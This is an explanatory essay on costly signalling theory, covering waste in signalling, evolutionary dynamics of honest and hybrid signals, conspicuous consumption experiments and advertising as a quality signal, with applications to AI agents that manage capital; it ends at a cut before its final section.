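Markets in which both sides choose seem less wasteful. Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela showed in 2009 that when two groups signal to each other to pair off, they spend exactly half of the total output on signals. Frankel and Kartik explain that each agent competes away only its own benefit from a better match, not its partner's. An agent looking for a business partner may therefore keep more of the gain than an agent bidding for a fixed prize.

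### What is left to compound

If the waste ratio is below one, the sender keeps part of the gain, and compounding can turn even a small part into a large difference in wealth. Suppose an agent's wealth grows at 10% per period if nobody recognises its quality and at 16% if everybody does. Recognition then adds six percentage points of growth, before subtracting the cost of the signal.

| Share of the gain spent | Growth per period | Wealth after 50 periods, relative to an unrecognised equal |
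|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 14.2 times |
| One third | 14% | 6.0 times |
| Half | 13% | 3.8 times |
| 90% | 10.6% | 1.3 times |

An agent in the textbook case ends up 3.8 times as rich as an equally good agent that nobody recognises, so the spending easily meets the break-even condition. An agent that competes with nine others for one prize ends up only 1.3 times as rich, and even this overestimates the advantage, because the six points are then an average over periods when it wins and periods when it pays for the signal and loses, and that irregularity slows compounding.

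The comparison also makes signalling in general look better than it is, because Frankel and Kartik measure the gain against being taken for the worst type. Receivers assume the worst about silent senders only because good senders signal. If nobody signalled, receivers would treat everyone as average. Suppose qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and β and σ are both 1. Honest signalling leaves a sender of quality 80 with 40 and the best sender with 50. Without signals, every sender would get 50. No sender can gain by going silent alone, because receivers would then assume its quality was 0.

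The spending is worthwhile overall only if recognition does something useful, such as directing more capital to better agents. Frankel and Kartik model employers that invest more in workers they believe to be better. With β at 2, honest signalling produces more than silence only if the standard deviation of quality, divided by its average, exceeds √(2/σ). For qualities spread evenly upwards from zero, that ratio is about 0.58, so σ must be above 6 and the waste ratio below a quarter.

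### Whether a population reaches honest signalling

All of this assumes that senders already signal honestly and receivers already believe them. Neither habit is useful without the other, because a sender wastes the resources it puts into signalling if receivers ignore it, and a receiver learns nothing by looking for signals that nobody sends.

Theorists often use replicator dynamics to study how such habits spread. In these equations, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. If x is the share, π the strategy's payoff and π̄ the average payoff, the share changes at a rate of x(π − π̄). The share of a strategy with 10% of the population that earns 1.2 when the average is 1 therefore initially grows at two percentage points per unit of time. The equations can describe animals that leave more offspring or firms that copy successful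 rivals. For signalling, theorists use one set of equations for senders and another for receivers, and each group's payoffs depend on what the other does.

*The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) models how behaviour changes over time in a simplified version of Spence's job market. Workers can always study, never study, or study only if they are productive. Employers can pay according to education or ignore it and pay everyone the average. Suppose half of the workers are productive, and the required education costs 0.75 for them and 1.5 for the rest. Honest signalling has a tipping point, at which half of the workers study only if productive and 75% of employers reward education. If both shares start above these levels, the population moves to honest signalling, and if both start below, workers stop studying. When the required education costs more, a larger share of employers must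 already reward it for honest signalling to take hold.

Wagner found that only a small share of the possible starting points led to honest signalling. When several honest outcomes were possible, the most starting points led to the one with the least costly effective signal. Selection thus works against waste even among populations that end up honest.

Biologists get similar results from the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to illustrate honest begging. A chick is either needy or healthy and can send a costly signal. Its parent cannot see which it is and must decide whether to give up some food. Huttegger and Zollman (2010) showed that honest signalling and silence are both stable in this game, and that for some costs and benefits evolution is more likely to lead to silence. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium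 Theories*, generated 1,000 random versions of the game, all of which allowed honest signalling, and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any populations became honest. More populations became honest when the signal was less costly.

Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* describes a 1997 finding by Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues that the cost of keeping a signal honest can be so high that senders and receivers would both be better off if the signal had never evolved. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, software agents learned the Sidney game by trial and error. Within a certain range of costs and benefits, most of them learned to hand over the resource without waiting for a signal.

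### Partly honest populations

In the partly honest outcome from the previous section, which lies between honesty and silence, some bad types cheat and receivers believe the signal only some of the time. Theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger showed in 2013 that many signalling games have one when the signal is too easy to send to keep every bad type out. In Quanta Magazine's peacock example, all high-quality males and some low-quality ones would grow long tails, and a peahen would accept a long-tailed male only some of the time.

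In the Sidney game, the hybrid equilibrium arises because parents and chicks keep adjusting to each other. If only needy chicks beg, parents do best to feed any chick that begs. Healthy chicks then gain by begging too. Once enough of them do, parents do better to ignore begging. Begging is then wasted effort, so fewer healthy chicks beg, and parents again do better to respond to it. Under replicator dynamics, populations near the hybrid keep circling it and never settle.

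Kane and Zollman compared the hybrid with honest signalling in a game where chicks had two signals, one costly enough to be fully honest and one not costly enough. In the vast majority of 1,000 random versions of this game, more starting populations reached the hybrid than reached full honesty. Full honesty did better only when both signals cost very little. Wagner made a similar comparison in Spence's job market and also found that more populations reached the hybrid, at every cost he tried for the less costly signal.

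A cheaper signal doesn't necessarily reduce spending, because more senders buy it. Suppose half of the workers in Wagner's model are productive, and the required education costs them 0.25 and the others 0.5. In the hybrid, all productive workers and half of the rest get educated, so two thirds of educated workers are productive. Spending averages 0.25 per worker. It also averages 0.25 under the cheapest fully honest requirement, which costs productive workers 0.5 and keeps everyone else out, so employers learn less in the hybrid for the same spending. If the requirement is one fifth as demanding as the honest one, average spending falls to 0.1.

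Chance also affects outcomes in nature and in markets. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) simulated populations of individuals with random variation and found that they moved towards the hybrid equilibrium but often swung widely around it. Such swings would make the return on visible spending unreliable for a good sender, because the same outlay would buy a lot of trust when cheats are rare and little after a wave of cheating.

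These simulations count against only one kind of honest signalling, the fully honest kind maintained by high costs. Kane and Zollman did not include signals that do little harm to honest senders but would severely harm liars, and they say that the hybrid still has to be compared with such alternatives. No one yet knows how common hybrids are in nature, partly because a hybrid can look like honest signalling with some noise.

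### Signals that reveal no quality

Costly signals can spread even when agents have no hidden quality to reveal. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated 1,800 agents with 100 possible signals. Each signal had a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5, the same for every agent, so single crossing did not hold. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a list of signals it would respond to by cooperating. Every generation, agents played one game in random pairs, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring. Mutations occasionally changed their signals and lists.

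In one version the game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation normally dies out in this game when players are paired at random and never meet again, but here it survived at a moderate level. In most pairs one agent cooperated and the other defected, and mutual cooperation was rare. Costly signals also survived, and how common a signal was depended more on its payoff after subtracting its cost than on the cost alone.

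The signals worked somewhat like passwords. A new signal could bring its senders cooperation until defectors adopted it and others stopped responding to it. Senders then did better with a different signal. Abolhasani and colleagues also tried equations that tracked only average behaviour. In these, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed, but it recovered when they added a bonus for rare signals. They chose the size of the bonus rather than deriving it, so this shows only that temporary protection of rare signals would be enough to explain the result.

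But in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, nearly all the agents cooperated, and they settled on a narrow set of signals that took little from their payoffs. Cooperation also rose in the prisoner's dilemma when the agents lived on a grid and dealt only with their neighbours, because local groups could agree on what a signal meant for longer.

Being treated as a cooperator was worth at least 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the highest signalling cost was at most a sixth of the possible gain. The simulation shows that moderate waste can survive selection where exploitation is common, but not that a waste ratio of a half or more would.

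### Individuals and groups

Costly signalling can benefit each individual and still slow the growth of the group. *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* (Holdahl and Wu, 2021) models this with a practice like Polynesian tattooing, which was extremely painful and could cause fatal infections. It compares two populations, each with strong and weak types that have to pair off. In one, individuals can't tell the types apart and pair at random. In the other, strong types identify each other by a signal that reduces their number of offspring by 0.1.

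In their main example, a strong individual leaves 1.15 offspring with a strong partner and 0.90 with a weak one. A weak individual leaves 0.85 with a strong partner and 0.80 with a weak one. Signalling gives a strong individual 1.05 offspring instead of 0.90. A weak individual that signalled would get 0.75 instead of 0.80, so only strong individuals signal, and each type pairs with its own kind.

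If 20% of each population is strong at the start, strong types spread faster in the signalling population, where they leave 1.05 offspring each, than in the silent one, where they pair at random and initially average 0.95. The signalling population is therefore larger at first. But strong types take over the silent population too, and once they make up 60% of it, at around the tenth generation, they also average 1.05. By about the 21st generation, the silent population is larger. In the long run it grows by 15% a generation, while the signalling population grows by only 5%.

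Strong individuals keep signalling even when almost no weak ones are left, because any who stopped would have to pair with a weak one. Frankel and Kartik's model has the same trap, in which good senders spend the full amount on signalling to avoid being mistaken for a type that is almost absent.

Individual selection can also eliminate signalling. Holdahl and Wu simulated a single population in which only some strong types inherited the habit of signalling. Silence did not prove weakness, because some strong types were silent from the beginning. As the weak died out, silent individuals increasingly paired with strong partners without using resources to signal, and they eventually replaced the signallers. Individual selection favours this signal only while fewer than 60% of the silent are strong.

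A steady supply of newcomers could keep the figure below that level. Holdahl and Wu suggest that signalling does better in fast-changing environments, where few individuals are well adapted at any one time. The same could be true of a market where anyone can launch AI agents of unknown quality, since new unreliable agents would keep replacing those that failed.

Competition between groups can favour either signallers or non-signallers. Holdahl and Wu modelled a war between their two populations in which each member killed a fixed number of opponents per generation. The signalling population could win if the war began early, while that population was still larger, and was fierce enough to end before the faster-growing silent population caught up. The signalling population lost if the war was late or mild.

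The earlier growth figures show the same conflict between individuals and groups. In a market where lenders judge borrowers by visible spending, good borrowers grow at 13% a period if they spend and 10% if they don't, so selection within the market favours spending. In a second market, where lenders can check quality at almost no cost, good borrowers grow at 16%, and after 50 periods they are 3.7 times as rich as the spenders in the first. If investors can move their money between the two markets, or lenders can copy the second market's way of checking quality, the first market will shrink.

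The first market is at this disadvantage only if the spending destroys resources. If its borrowers prove their quality by giving money to other productive members of the market, the market keeps the capital. Selection among groups therefore selects much more strongly against destroying money than against giving it to other members.

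## Conspicuous consumption and access to partners and credit

The American economist Thorstein Veblen gave the best-known account of visible spending in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that the rich buy expensive things largely to prove that they can afford them, and he named the habit conspicuous consumption. He thought that wasted time could serve the same purpose, since only people who don't have to work can spend years on dead languages or elaborate manners.

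For most of the century after Veblen, economists argued about why people buy luxuries but didn't measure what buyers get in return, such as a loan or a good business partner. Experimenters have since measured some of these returns, with mixed results for buyers.

### What counts as a Veblen good

A Veblen good is one that people buy more of when its price rises, because the higher price makes it more impressive to own. Suppose a shop sells 100 handbags a month at £2,000, raises the price to £3,000, and then sells 120. This shows that the handbag is a Veblen good only if nothing else has changed. If a film star started carrying it that month, demand may have risen first and led the shop to raise the price, and the new customers might all have preferred to pay less.

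The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. It is negative for almost all goods. The handbag's elasticity would be about +0.4, since its sales rose by 20% when its price rose by 50%.

Economists also use the term "Veblen effect" in a weaker sense, for knowingly paying more for one product than for another that works just as well. Signalling can explain this, but only under an unusual condition.

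### Why anyone would overpay

Bagwell and Bernheim (1996), in *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, modelled buyers who want others to think them rich. They found that such buyers ordinarily will not pay more than a product costs to make if their preferences satisfy single crossing. A rich buyer can usually deter imitators with less sacrifice by buying something bigger or better at cost, because they enjoy the extra size or quality. Overpaying for a watch could also signal wealth, since losing £1,000 hurts a poor buyer more than a rich one, but the buyer would get no such enjoyment from the extra money.

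Suppose that any household gains 1,000 units of satisfaction from being taken for rich, and that a rich household loses 1 unit for each £1 of private spending it gives up, while a poor one loses 2. A £500 markup on a house would deter poor imitators, who would lose 1,000 units by paying it, while a rich household would lose 500. Now suppose the rich household instead buys a larger house at cost, and each extra pound's worth of house gives any household half a unit of satisfaction. The net loss per extra pound is then 0.5 units for the rich household and 1.5 for the poor one. About £667 of extra house is enough to deter the poor household, and the rich household loses only about 333 units. A builder who sold larger houses at cost would therefore take all the customers of one who charged a markup.

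Single crossing here means that a richer household will always pay more than a poorer one for a little extra of the visible good. In the example, an extra pound's worth of house is worth 50p to the rich household and 25p to the poor one. The condition fails when the extra is a nuisance, such as a fourth gold watch that has to be insured and kept in a safe. If each extra pound's worth of watches takes away half a unit of satisfaction, the rich household would lose 600 units by buying enough of them to deter imitators. It would still lose only 500 units by paying a markup, so it is now better off overpaying for one watch.

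Bagwell and Bernheim found that, in that case, budget brands sell at marginal cost, the cost of making one more, while luxury brands that are no better sell for more. A rival cannot win customers by charging less for the same watch, because a cheaper watch would not prove that its owner was rich. In *Conspicuous Consumption, Pure Profits, and the Luxury Tax*, an earlier version of the work, Bagwell and Bernheim (1992) showed that luxury producers keep this premium even under perfect competition. They concluded that a suitably designed luxury tax would fall on pure profits and not distort what people buy. Buyers care about the total price, so the government could take part of the premium without making the watch less impressive.

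The premium is therefore a transfer from the buyer to the brand's owners, who can invest it. An investor who owned shares in luxury brands but didn't buy luxury goods would profit from other people's conspicuous consumption.

### Who spends on visible goods

How much a household needs to spend on display depends on what observers would otherwise assume about it. In *Conspicuous Consumption and Race*, Charles, Hurst and Roussanov (2009) studied this using American household spending data from 1986 to 2002. Slate reported before publication that they found Black and Hispanic households spent up to 30% more on clothes, cars and jewellery than white households with comparable incomes.

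The income of each household's reference group, defined by race and state, accounted for most of this difference. Within each racial group, households spent less on visible goods where the group's average income was higher. Knowledge at Wharton's *Conspicuous Consumption and Race* reports the same pattern among poor families, both Black and white, who spend more on visible goods if they live in poor communities.

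The model of waste in the previous section similarly predicts that a household of a given wealth spends more on display when the poorest member of its group is poorer. The poorest member spends nothing, and each richer household has to spend enough to distinguish itself from everyone poorer than itself. In the textbook case, a household with a wealth of 50 spends 24 on display if the poorest member has 10, but only 9 if the poorest has 40.

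Charles and colleagues also considered whether spending on display helps to explain why minority households spend less on health and education and accumulate less wealth. We would expect this from the compounding arithmetic if the display brought in nothing. But their data are observational, and the researchers did not assign anyone to a richer or poorer group, so the differences may reflect different tastes among households in different places.

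Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017), in *Status Goods*, avoided the problem of taste by separating a product's status from its usefulness. They worked with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card was dark purple, with "Platinum" in large letters across the front. New customers normally needed an annual income of about $35,500 to get one. The bank offered to sell upgrades to 835 customers, some to the platinum card and others to a nondescript card with the same benefits.

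Of the customers offered the platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered only its benefits. The 7.3-percentage-point gap is large for this market, since take-up rose by only 3.7 points when the bank called back people who had declined the benefits and offered them a 25% discount.

Customers also gave up money to use the platinum card where others could see it. Platinum cardholders used their card more in bars and restaurants, and 48% of those who paid for a restaurant meal with it passed up a discount or cash back on another card they held.

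A second experiment tested what happens when poorer people gain access to the signal. The bank offered platinum holders a "diamond" card that cost more and had no extra benefits. Only 22% wanted it, compared with 41% of those who first learned that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum. The sample had only 93 customers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits the theory that better types move to a more expensive signal once worse types can obtain the current one.

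People may buy luxuries partly to feel better about themselves, and not only to attract partners or lenders. In an online test with 405 participants, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of them to write about an event that had made them proud. Those participants then put a lower value on vouchers for luxury clothing. If self-esteem is part of the motive, people may keep buying luxuries even when no lender or partner is impressed.

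### What a loan officer makes of it

Evidence that visible signs of wealth attract capital is rarer. The clearest comes from *Worth Your Weight* (Macchi 2023), a study of obesity as a status symbol in Kampala, Uganda. In poor countries, rich people are more likely to be obese, and many people associate fatness with prosperity. Macchi chose body weight because a lender cannot seize it, whereas a car or watch might reassure a lender simply because the lender could sell it.

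Macchi made thinner and fatter versions of 30 portraits and showed them to 511 residents. The residents judged the people in the fatter versions to be richer, about as rich as someone of normal weight who owned a car. They did not judge the people in the fatter versions to be more attractive, healthy, able or trustworthy.

The main experiment involved 238 professional loan officers at 146 licensed institutions. Each officer reviewed invented loan applications, built from interviews with real prospective borrowers, with either the thinner or the fatter portrait attached. The officers knew the applications were invented, but Macchi would later refer real borrowers to them based on their choices. Most had reason to want good borrowers because they were self-employed or their pay depended on performance.

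Across 6,645 evaluations, the officers rated applicants with the fatter portrait as more creditworthy and more likely to be approved. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to ask for a meeting with them. Being obese helped an applicant about as much as reporting a 60% higher income.

Macchi also had the officers assess applications that stated the borrower's occupation, collateral and earnings. On these, the advantage of being obese was 50% to 70% smaller, because the officers had been using weight as a substitute for financial information. Some advantage may have remained because they could not check the information. They described it as not very reliable, and they trusted it more when it came with the fatter portrait. Clerc, Gosselin-Pali and Wendling, in *A Replication of Macchi (2023)*, reproduced the results from the original data, which rules out errors of calculation but does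 not test whether other lenders behave the same way.

A response of 3 percentage points would justify very little spending on display. In the lending example at the start, an agent that borrowed at 6% ended the year with 114, compared with 110 without the loan. A display that raised the chance of getting that loan by 3 points would bring in 0.12 on average, so it would slow the agent's growth if it cost more than about 0.1% of the agent's wealth a year. This calculation is rough because the experiment measured interest in meeting a borrower, and an impressed lender might also offer a larger loan or a lower rate. Still, a borrower in Kampala would need a much larger effect to justify buying an expensive car to make a better first impression.

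People may not know how small the effect is. When Macchi asked residents to guess the officers' evaluations, they overestimated the advantage of being obese by more than a factor of two. They also thought the income gap between obese and normal-weight people was two to three times its actual size. Anyone who relied on such beliefs would spend too much on display, and a rival who had measured how people actually respond to display would grow faster.

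Body weight also differs from a luxury purchase in that genes and early childhood affect it, so observers cannot easily tell whether someone chose it to impress them. They usually can tell with a watch or a logo, and they may hold the attempt to impress against the owner.

### When display puts partners off

Garcia, Weaver and Chen, in *The Status Signals Paradox*, asked shoppers in a rich American suburb to imagine going to a wedding party hoping to make close friends. About two thirds said they would take a luxury car over a basic one. Other shoppers imagined seeing a stranger arrive in one of the two cars. Their interest in befriending the stranger averaged 3.8 out of 7 if the car was a luxury model and 5.4 if it was basic.

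The researchers found the same reaction when students believed they were about to meet someone. Each student read two profiles and chose one person to talk to. The share who chose the first person fell from 48% to 23% when that person's profile listed a BMW and a Canada Goose coat instead of a Honda and an inexpensive coat. A sample of high earners also preferred to befriend people with basic cars, even though most of them chose the BMW for themselves, so envy of richer people does not seem to be the whole explanation.

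In an online experiment with 251 people, the effect of driving a luxury car depended on what the observer wanted. 58% wanted to be friends with a stranger who drove a luxury car, compared with 93% for a basic car. When the aim was to find competent business contacts, 89% were interested in the driver of the luxury car and 73% in the driver of the basic one. This second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073), so there is weaker evidence that display attracts business contacts than that it puts off potential friends.

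Many business relationships also depend on whether the other side will cooperate when it could profit by defecting. Srna, Barasch and Small (2022), in *On the Value of Modesty*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma. Players had to do a tedious typing task, and each could push work onto a partner. Each had 30 units of work if both cooperated and 60 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector had none and the partner had 90.

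Before choosing whether to cooperate, each of 303 players saw a cartoon figure that their partner had supposedly designed. When the figure's shirt had a luxury logo, 45% of players cooperated, compared with 57% when it had none. Players also expected less cooperation from partners whose figures wore logos. They judged these partners to be richer, but that did not account for the result. Players seem to have objected to the showing off rather than the wealth.

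In a second experiment, 199 players designed their own figures before they knew about the game. When the game was played, 38% cooperated with partners who had chosen a luxury brand and 54% with partners who had not. Only 27% of those who chose a luxury logo for themselves cooperated, compared with 53% of the rest, so players had reason to treat the logo as a sign that a partner was less likely to cooperate.

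These logos were free, since any player could add one with a click. The experiments therefore show how people react to self-promotion, and a real Rolex might do more to offset the bad impression by proving that its owner has money. In earlier experiments with real clothes, which Srna and colleagues review, people in upper-class clothing got better results in negotiations, and strangers were more willing to do favours for someone whose clothes had a prestigious logo. Kellogg Insight's *With Status Symbols, Let Someone Else Do the Bragging* reports that, in this research, a visible status symbol generally makes its wearer seem more competent but less warm.

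These findings fit together if a partner cares about two hidden qualities, the ability to pay and the willingness to pay. Suppose a supplier thinks that a plainly dressed stranger is 70% likely to be able to pay and 90% likely to be willing, which gives a 63% chance of payment. An expensive watch might raise the estimate of ability to 85% and lower the estimate of willingness to 70%. The chance of payment would fall to just under 60%, so the watch would hurt its owner. But if a court can make anyone pay who is able to, only ability matters and the watch helps. Display should therefore work best on a lender who has good legal protection and cannot see the borrower's accounts, and worst on a partner who has to rely on goodwill.

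People appear to understand this to some extent. In three further experiments, Srna and colleagues found that participants avoided status symbols when they benefited from looking cooperative. But Garcia and colleagues' participants kept choosing the luxury car even when it lost them friends.

### Competing for status by saving

People can compete for status by saving as well as by spending. In *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992) observe that markets do not allocate everything people want. Nobody sells the best seat at dinner or the most desirable spouse, so societies allocate such things by rank. If rank depends on wealth, people have an additional reason to accumulate it and therefore save more.

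Cole and colleagues illustrate this with a model of marriage. Each father divides his wealth between his own consumption and a bequest to his son. Women differ in a quality that every man values, and they accept the richest man who proposes. The son with the largest bequest therefore marries the most desirable woman, the son with the second largest marries the next, and so on.

Suppose all fathers start with the same wealth. The father whose son will marry the least desirable woman gains nothing by competing, so he saves as much as he would anyway, while all the others save more. Since any father could have copied any other, they must all end up equally satisfied. A father whose son marries well has given up just enough consumption to cancel the benefit.

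The extra saving can be very large. Let fathers have logarithmic utility and give their sons' welfare the same weight as their own, and let the value of a bride range from 0 to 1 on the same scale. The father at the bottom then saves half of his output. If λ is the share that another father consumes and j is the value of his son's bride, equal satisfaction requires

λ(1 − λ) = ¼e^(−j).

For the father at the top, j is 1 and λ is about 0.10, so he saves 90%.

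Competition for a better match uses up the entire gain from it, much as competition among many contestants for one prize uses up nearly all of the prize's value. But here families compete by adding to their capital. A family that competes hard for status ends up with a larger share of the wealth, and a society of such families grows faster than one in which rank is inherited and extra saving cannot improve it. Cole and colleagues offered this as one reason why countries with similar people and technology might grow at different rates.

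The fathers compete by saving because everyone in the model can see how rich everyone else is. *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models*, a later paper in the same line of work, found that a concern for relative wealth can produce conspicuous consumption when wealth is not directly observable, because people then have to spend some of their wealth on things others can see. Status competition may thus speed up accumulation when wealth is visible and drain it when wealth is hidden. If lenders could see an AI agent's balance, the agent would impress them most by not spending it.

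### Language models with human tastes

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tried to produce conspicuous consumption among LLM agents. Fifty agents, all running on Gemma-3-27B, played residents of Los Angeles for five simulated days. Each had an invented life history and an amount of cash, with some agents poor and others very rich.

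Each day began with five rounds in which agents traded food, clothing, gadgets and accessories, from street tacos to Rolex watches. The agents then experienced ordinary events, such as a day at work, and went on a "first date" with another agent. Each read a description of one thing its date was wearing, and the two talked for 80 turns. The agents remembered what they had seen and heard when they returned to the market the next morning. In a control condition, agents traded but had no dates.

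The researchers ran each condition ten times. They also repeated the experiment with invented brands, such as the "Auric Meridian Watch", and ran a version in which sellers could not raise their prices.

| Condition | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
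| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

Dates made the agents buy many more status goods, whether or not the brands were real. In one run, the asking price of a Beanie Baby, a small stuffed toy, rose from $9 to $200. Demand for another toy, the Labubu doll, had a price elasticity of +1.45, and Cross and colleagues describe it as a Veblen good, though it may not meet the strict definition. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from this figure whether the price raised demand or demand raised the price, and with so many products, one unusual result could be due to chance. For mid-range and expensive clothing and accessories as a group, the elasticity was −6.64, so agents bought much less when prices rose.

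Cross and colleagues attribute the demand to imitation: an agent picks the action that seems appropriate for someone like itself, and buying a handbag seems more appropriate each time the agent sees one or hears one praised. Their main evidence is that demand grew even in the version with fixed prices. They argue that it should have collapsed there if agents wanted luxuries because they were expensive or becoming more so. They conclude that hype creates demand, which then pushes up prices.

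Some runs also continued for five more days with added "influencers" who dismissed mainstream luxury as inauthentic and praised either streetwear or vintage goods. Demand rose for whichever style the influencers praised, which again suggests imitation. The Chanel handbag kept most of its value despite the criticism.

Imitation explains well why the dates mattered, but the fixed prices are weaker evidence that cost did not matter. They kept the Rolex from becoming more expensive, but it still cost far more than a taco, so it could still have served as proof of wealth. A better test would make the luxury goods as cheap as ordinary ones and see whether agents still wanted them. The invented brands also do not remove everything the model had learned about luxury, because they came with similar prices and descriptions, and a name like "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" sounds expensive.

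The experiment is weak evidence of how competition would affect AI agents that manage capital, because each agent had to consider what kind of person it was and what such a person would do before acting. A model trained on human writing answers such questions by drawing on human habits. A company that gave its purchasing agent a human persona might therefore end up buying status goods because the agent had copied a human taste, not because buying them had proved profitable.

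The design also left out the returns that could make display profitable. A successful date led to memories and conversation, but not to a loan or a contract. The same 50 agents took part throughout, so none went bankrupt or multiplied. An agent that ignored the handbags would have finished with more cash, but could not have used it to gain a larger share of the population.

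## Advertising as money visibly spent

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that an expensive advertising campaign may show buyers that the seller expects its customers to come back. That would be more useful to buyers than what a luxury watch shows, which is at most that its owner has money. The argument could explain why firms pay for advertisements that show a footballer, a sunset and a brand name, and contain almost nothing a buyer could check.

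### How an empty advertisement can inform

LibreTexts' *Advertising as Information* describes Nelson's distinction between search characteristics, which buyers can judge before they pay, and experience characteristics, which they learn only by using the product. The colour of a sofa is a search characteristic, so a furniture shop gains little by lying about it. The taste of a restaurant's food is an experience characteristic. Diners learn nothing from a restaurant's claim that its food is delicious, because any restaurant can say so, but they may learn something from how much it spent on advertising.

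Suppose two new restaurants could each attract 1,000 first-time customers with an advertising campaign if people took it as a sign of quality. A first meal brings in £5 of profit, and a satisfied customer brings in another £20 on later visits. The good restaurant satisfies 90% of its customers and the bad one 10%. A first-time customer is therefore worth an average of £23 to the good restaurant and £7 to the bad one. Only the good restaurant can profit from a campaign that costs between £7,000 and £23,000, so diners who see one can infer that the food is good. The advertisements can show anything, as long as people can tell that they were expensive.

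The campaign would cost both restaurants the same, but it distinguishes them because only one would gain enough to justify the expense. Similarly, hungry and full chicks face the same danger when they beg, but the hungry ones gain more from being fed.

The argument fails if bad sellers make much more on the first sale than good ones do. If the bad restaurant used ingredients so cheap that it made £25 on a first meal, a first-time customer would be worth £27 to it, and it could outspend the good restaurant. Richard Schmalensee showed in 1978 that such sellers may even advertise the most.

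### Why price carries part of the signal

A seller can also reveal quality through its price. In a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, the seller of a new product chooses both an introductory price and how much to spend on advertising that contains no direct information about quality.

Suppose two firms each launch a coffee, one good and one bad. The good coffee costs £10 a bag to produce and the bad one costs £4. If buyers believe a coffee is good, 1,000 will buy it at £14, but only the 600 keenest will pay £16. Those 600 return to a good coffee and bring in another £12 each. The other 400 are bargain hunters who never return. Nobody returns to a bad coffee or buys one known to be bad.

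| Price | Good firm's profit before advertising | Bad firm's profit before advertising, if it passes for good |
|---|---|---|
| £14 | £11,200 | £10,000 |
| £16 | £10,800 | £7,200 |

At £14, the good firm must spend £10,000 on advertising to make imitation unprofitable, and it keeps £1,200. At £16, it must spend £7,200 and keeps £3,600. The higher price reduces profit before advertising by £400 for the good firm and £2,800 for the bad firm, because each lost bargain hunter would have brought the good firm £4 and the bad firm £10. The good firm cuts its waste ratio from 89% to 68% by putting part of the signal into its price.

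If the better product costs no more to make, a low introductory price signals quality better than empty advertising does, and the good firm may not need to advertise this way. Suppose a discount attracts 100 extra customers at a loss of £5 each. The bad firm loses £500 because those customers don't buy again, while the good firm gains £700 if each of them later brings in £12.

The 1988 paper *Advertising and Limit Pricing* reaches a similar conclusion about a related problem. In its model, an established firm shows a potential rival that its costs are low by cutting its price and spending more on advertising that attracts customers. It does not use advertising that merely burns money, because burning £1,000 costs every firm the same, whereas a firm with low costs loses less than others by selling more at a low price.

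A seller that spends heavily on empty advertising therefore needs a reason why a price change could not do the same job for less.

### A brand as something to lose

Nelson's sellers are good or bad from the start. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) instead asked why a firm that can make a good product would not switch to a bad one and keep the savings. They assumed that no court enforces promises of quality, that managers place no value on honesty, and that every buyer hears about any cheating after one period.

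Such a firm may cheat even if every customer would hear about it. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm earns nothing extra on future sales and so loses nothing when customers leave. It will stay honest only if the price includes a premium that it would lose by cheating.

Suppose a good unit costs £10 to make and a bad one that looks the same costs £6. A firm that sells bad units as good saves £4 a unit once, but loses its premium over the £10 cost in every later period. At 5% interest a period, a premium of 20p in every later period is worth £4 today, so the firm stays honest if the price is above £10.20. If customers buy only once every ten years and interest is 5% a year, the premium has to exceed about £2.50. Brands are therefore a cheaper guarantee of quality for things that people buy often.

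The premium attracts competitors, but they cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers know that a firm without a premium will cheat. They compete instead by spending on signs, logos and advertising that would be worthless to anyone else. A firm that sells 1,000 units a period earns £200 in premiums, and competition pushes its brand spending up to £4,000, the present value of those premiums. Klein and Leffler compare this outlay to collateral, because a firm that cheats loses the value of what it spent. Unlike collateral, however, the money is never returned. It has gone to the owner of the billboard, and the firm recovers it through the higher price.

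The £200 is a 5% return on £4,000, so a firm that invests in its brand grows exactly as fast as it would by buying machines. Brand spending of this kind is closer to reinvestment than to consumption, although it loses its value as soon as the firm cheats.

Advertising has another use when buyers do not know a firm's costs and so cannot tell whether its premium is large enough. Visible spending helps them estimate what the firm has at stake. This may explain why firms mention that a product has appeared on television and publicise the huge fees they pay celebrities, whether or not the celebrities use the product.

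Klein and Leffler called Nelson's argument circular, because buyers respond to advertising only if good sellers advertise more, and good sellers advertise more only if buyers respond. But the two behaviours can sustain each other, as in any separating outcome, provided a first sale is worth more to good sellers than to bad ones.

Klein and Leffler's mechanism fails if a cheat can reopen under a new name, which they rule out by assumption. It also fails if everyone knows when a firm will close, because the firm has nothing to lose in its last period, and buyers who foresee this will not trust it in the period before either. It may also fail if a cheat can increase its output. At an interest rate of 5%, no premium is high enough to deter cheating if a cheat can sell more than about 20 times as much as an honest firm. A bakery could not expand that much, but an AI agent that sells a digital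 service might, since it can run extra copies of itself at little cost.

### How to tell signalling from its rivals

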